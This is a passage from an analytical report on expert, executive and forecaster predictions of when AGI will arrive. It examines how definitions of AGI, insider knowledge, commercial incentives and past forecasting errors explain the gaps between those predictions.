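| AAAI | Scaling current approaches yields AGI | Up to 475 researchers | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | All occupations are fully automatable | Same survey | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | Experts | 80% before 2100, and if so a median of 2050 |
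| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Different definitions of AGI can explain a gap as large as the one between leaders and researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition can move it by another 10 to 15 years. Brockman's prediction of a couple of years and the expert panel's date of 2050 are a little over 20 years apart, but Brockman's definition allows AGI to be jagged, while the panel's requires it to outperform most professionals in every office job.

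That doesn't prove that definitions account for the whole gap. A better test is to ask different groups the same precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Experts also disagree on identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

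Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their study, which human researchers then checked and revised.)

Some of the remaining disagreement is about scaling. In a survey of 350 experts by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of countries and other groups would. CFR suspects that the first group expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep the best models expensive, and that the second expects breakthroughs that would make them smaller and cheaper.

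The groups' predictions also overlap more than their averages suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Researchers therefore considered Amodei's timeline of "one to two years" unlikely but possible, even by a stricter standard than his.

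### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Leaders of AI companies know things that outside forecasters don't, because they see new models months before the public does and have internal results on how performance rises with compute. The surveys probably underweight this knowledge. AI Impacts recruits people through academic publications, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because these companies publish less than they used to. The AAAI respondents were also mostly academics.

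Inside knowledge is most useful for short forecasts. Someone who has used next year's model has a great advantage in predicting next year's benchmark scores, but less of one in judging whether an ability that current models lack will arrive by 2030, because no company has built its 2030 models yet.

Leaders also benefit when people believe that AGI is near. Altman argues for exponentially growing investment, which his company needs, in the same essay where he claims that AGI is coming into view. Huang's company sells AI chips, and Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund based on his views about AI. R&D World reports that Marcus said in October 2025 that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. He has something at stake too, because he has built much of his public reputation on predicting that scaling will fail.

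A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is insincere. People who already think AGI is near are more likely to start or join an AI company, so we would expect insiders to predict early dates even if nobody exaggerated. For the same reason, agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference Field and colleagues found between company researchers and academics could come from what insiders know or from who chooses to work at AI companies.

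Statements that go against a leader's interest are more informative. In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, and Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr. Slower progress would delay the products their investors are paying for. It might also protect the companies that are already ahead, so these statements aren't conclusive evidence, but they are hard to explain if Amodei and Altman privately think AGI is far away.

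### Who has been wrong, and about what

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. According to AAAI, the field went through several "winters" because of such promises, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future.

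Some recent forecasts by company leaders have also failed. In April 2024, Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025, or within two years. By January 2026, he was predicting the end of 2026 or 2027, so his expected date had moved later by about as much time as had passed.

Surveyed researchers, by contrast, have been moving their dates earlier. Over eight years, the date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys went from 45 years away to 18. Forecasters who notice that they keep moving their date earlier should suspect that the current one is still too late. But they can't be sure, because different people answered each round, and the older forecasts may have been less accurate than the newer ones. Experts have also given similar dates before. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, published in Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress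 in artificial intelligence*, they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, although that survey used a less demanding definition.

Forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI on specific tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI systems did so in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But something similar happened in 2026, when the institute asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview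 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' answer implied that time horizons would double about every seven months, the pace METR originally found for the years since 2019. Extending that pace from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would give eight hours by autumn 2027. But the experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, so they expected progress to slow considerably. They may be right, but they would need a reason to expect a slowdown that is strong enough to outweigh their recent underestimates.

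Critics of scaling have a mixed record too. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and R&D World notes that many users were unhappy with it at launch. He took this and the weak reception of Meta's Llama 4 as signs that scaling was fading. A year later, models were doing far better on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics, though some of that progress came from new methods.

The early optimists were wrong mainly in their predictions about machines that could do everything, while recent forecasters were wrong about results on tests with clear answers. AI's better-than-forecast results in a mathematics contest are some reason to expect faster progress on other checkable tasks. They are a weaker reason to expect AI to outperform professionals in every occupation sooner, because they provide little evidence about the abilities that models still lack. No AGI forecast has yet had an outcome that all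 sides accept, so Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has no resolved forecasts with which to check its methods.
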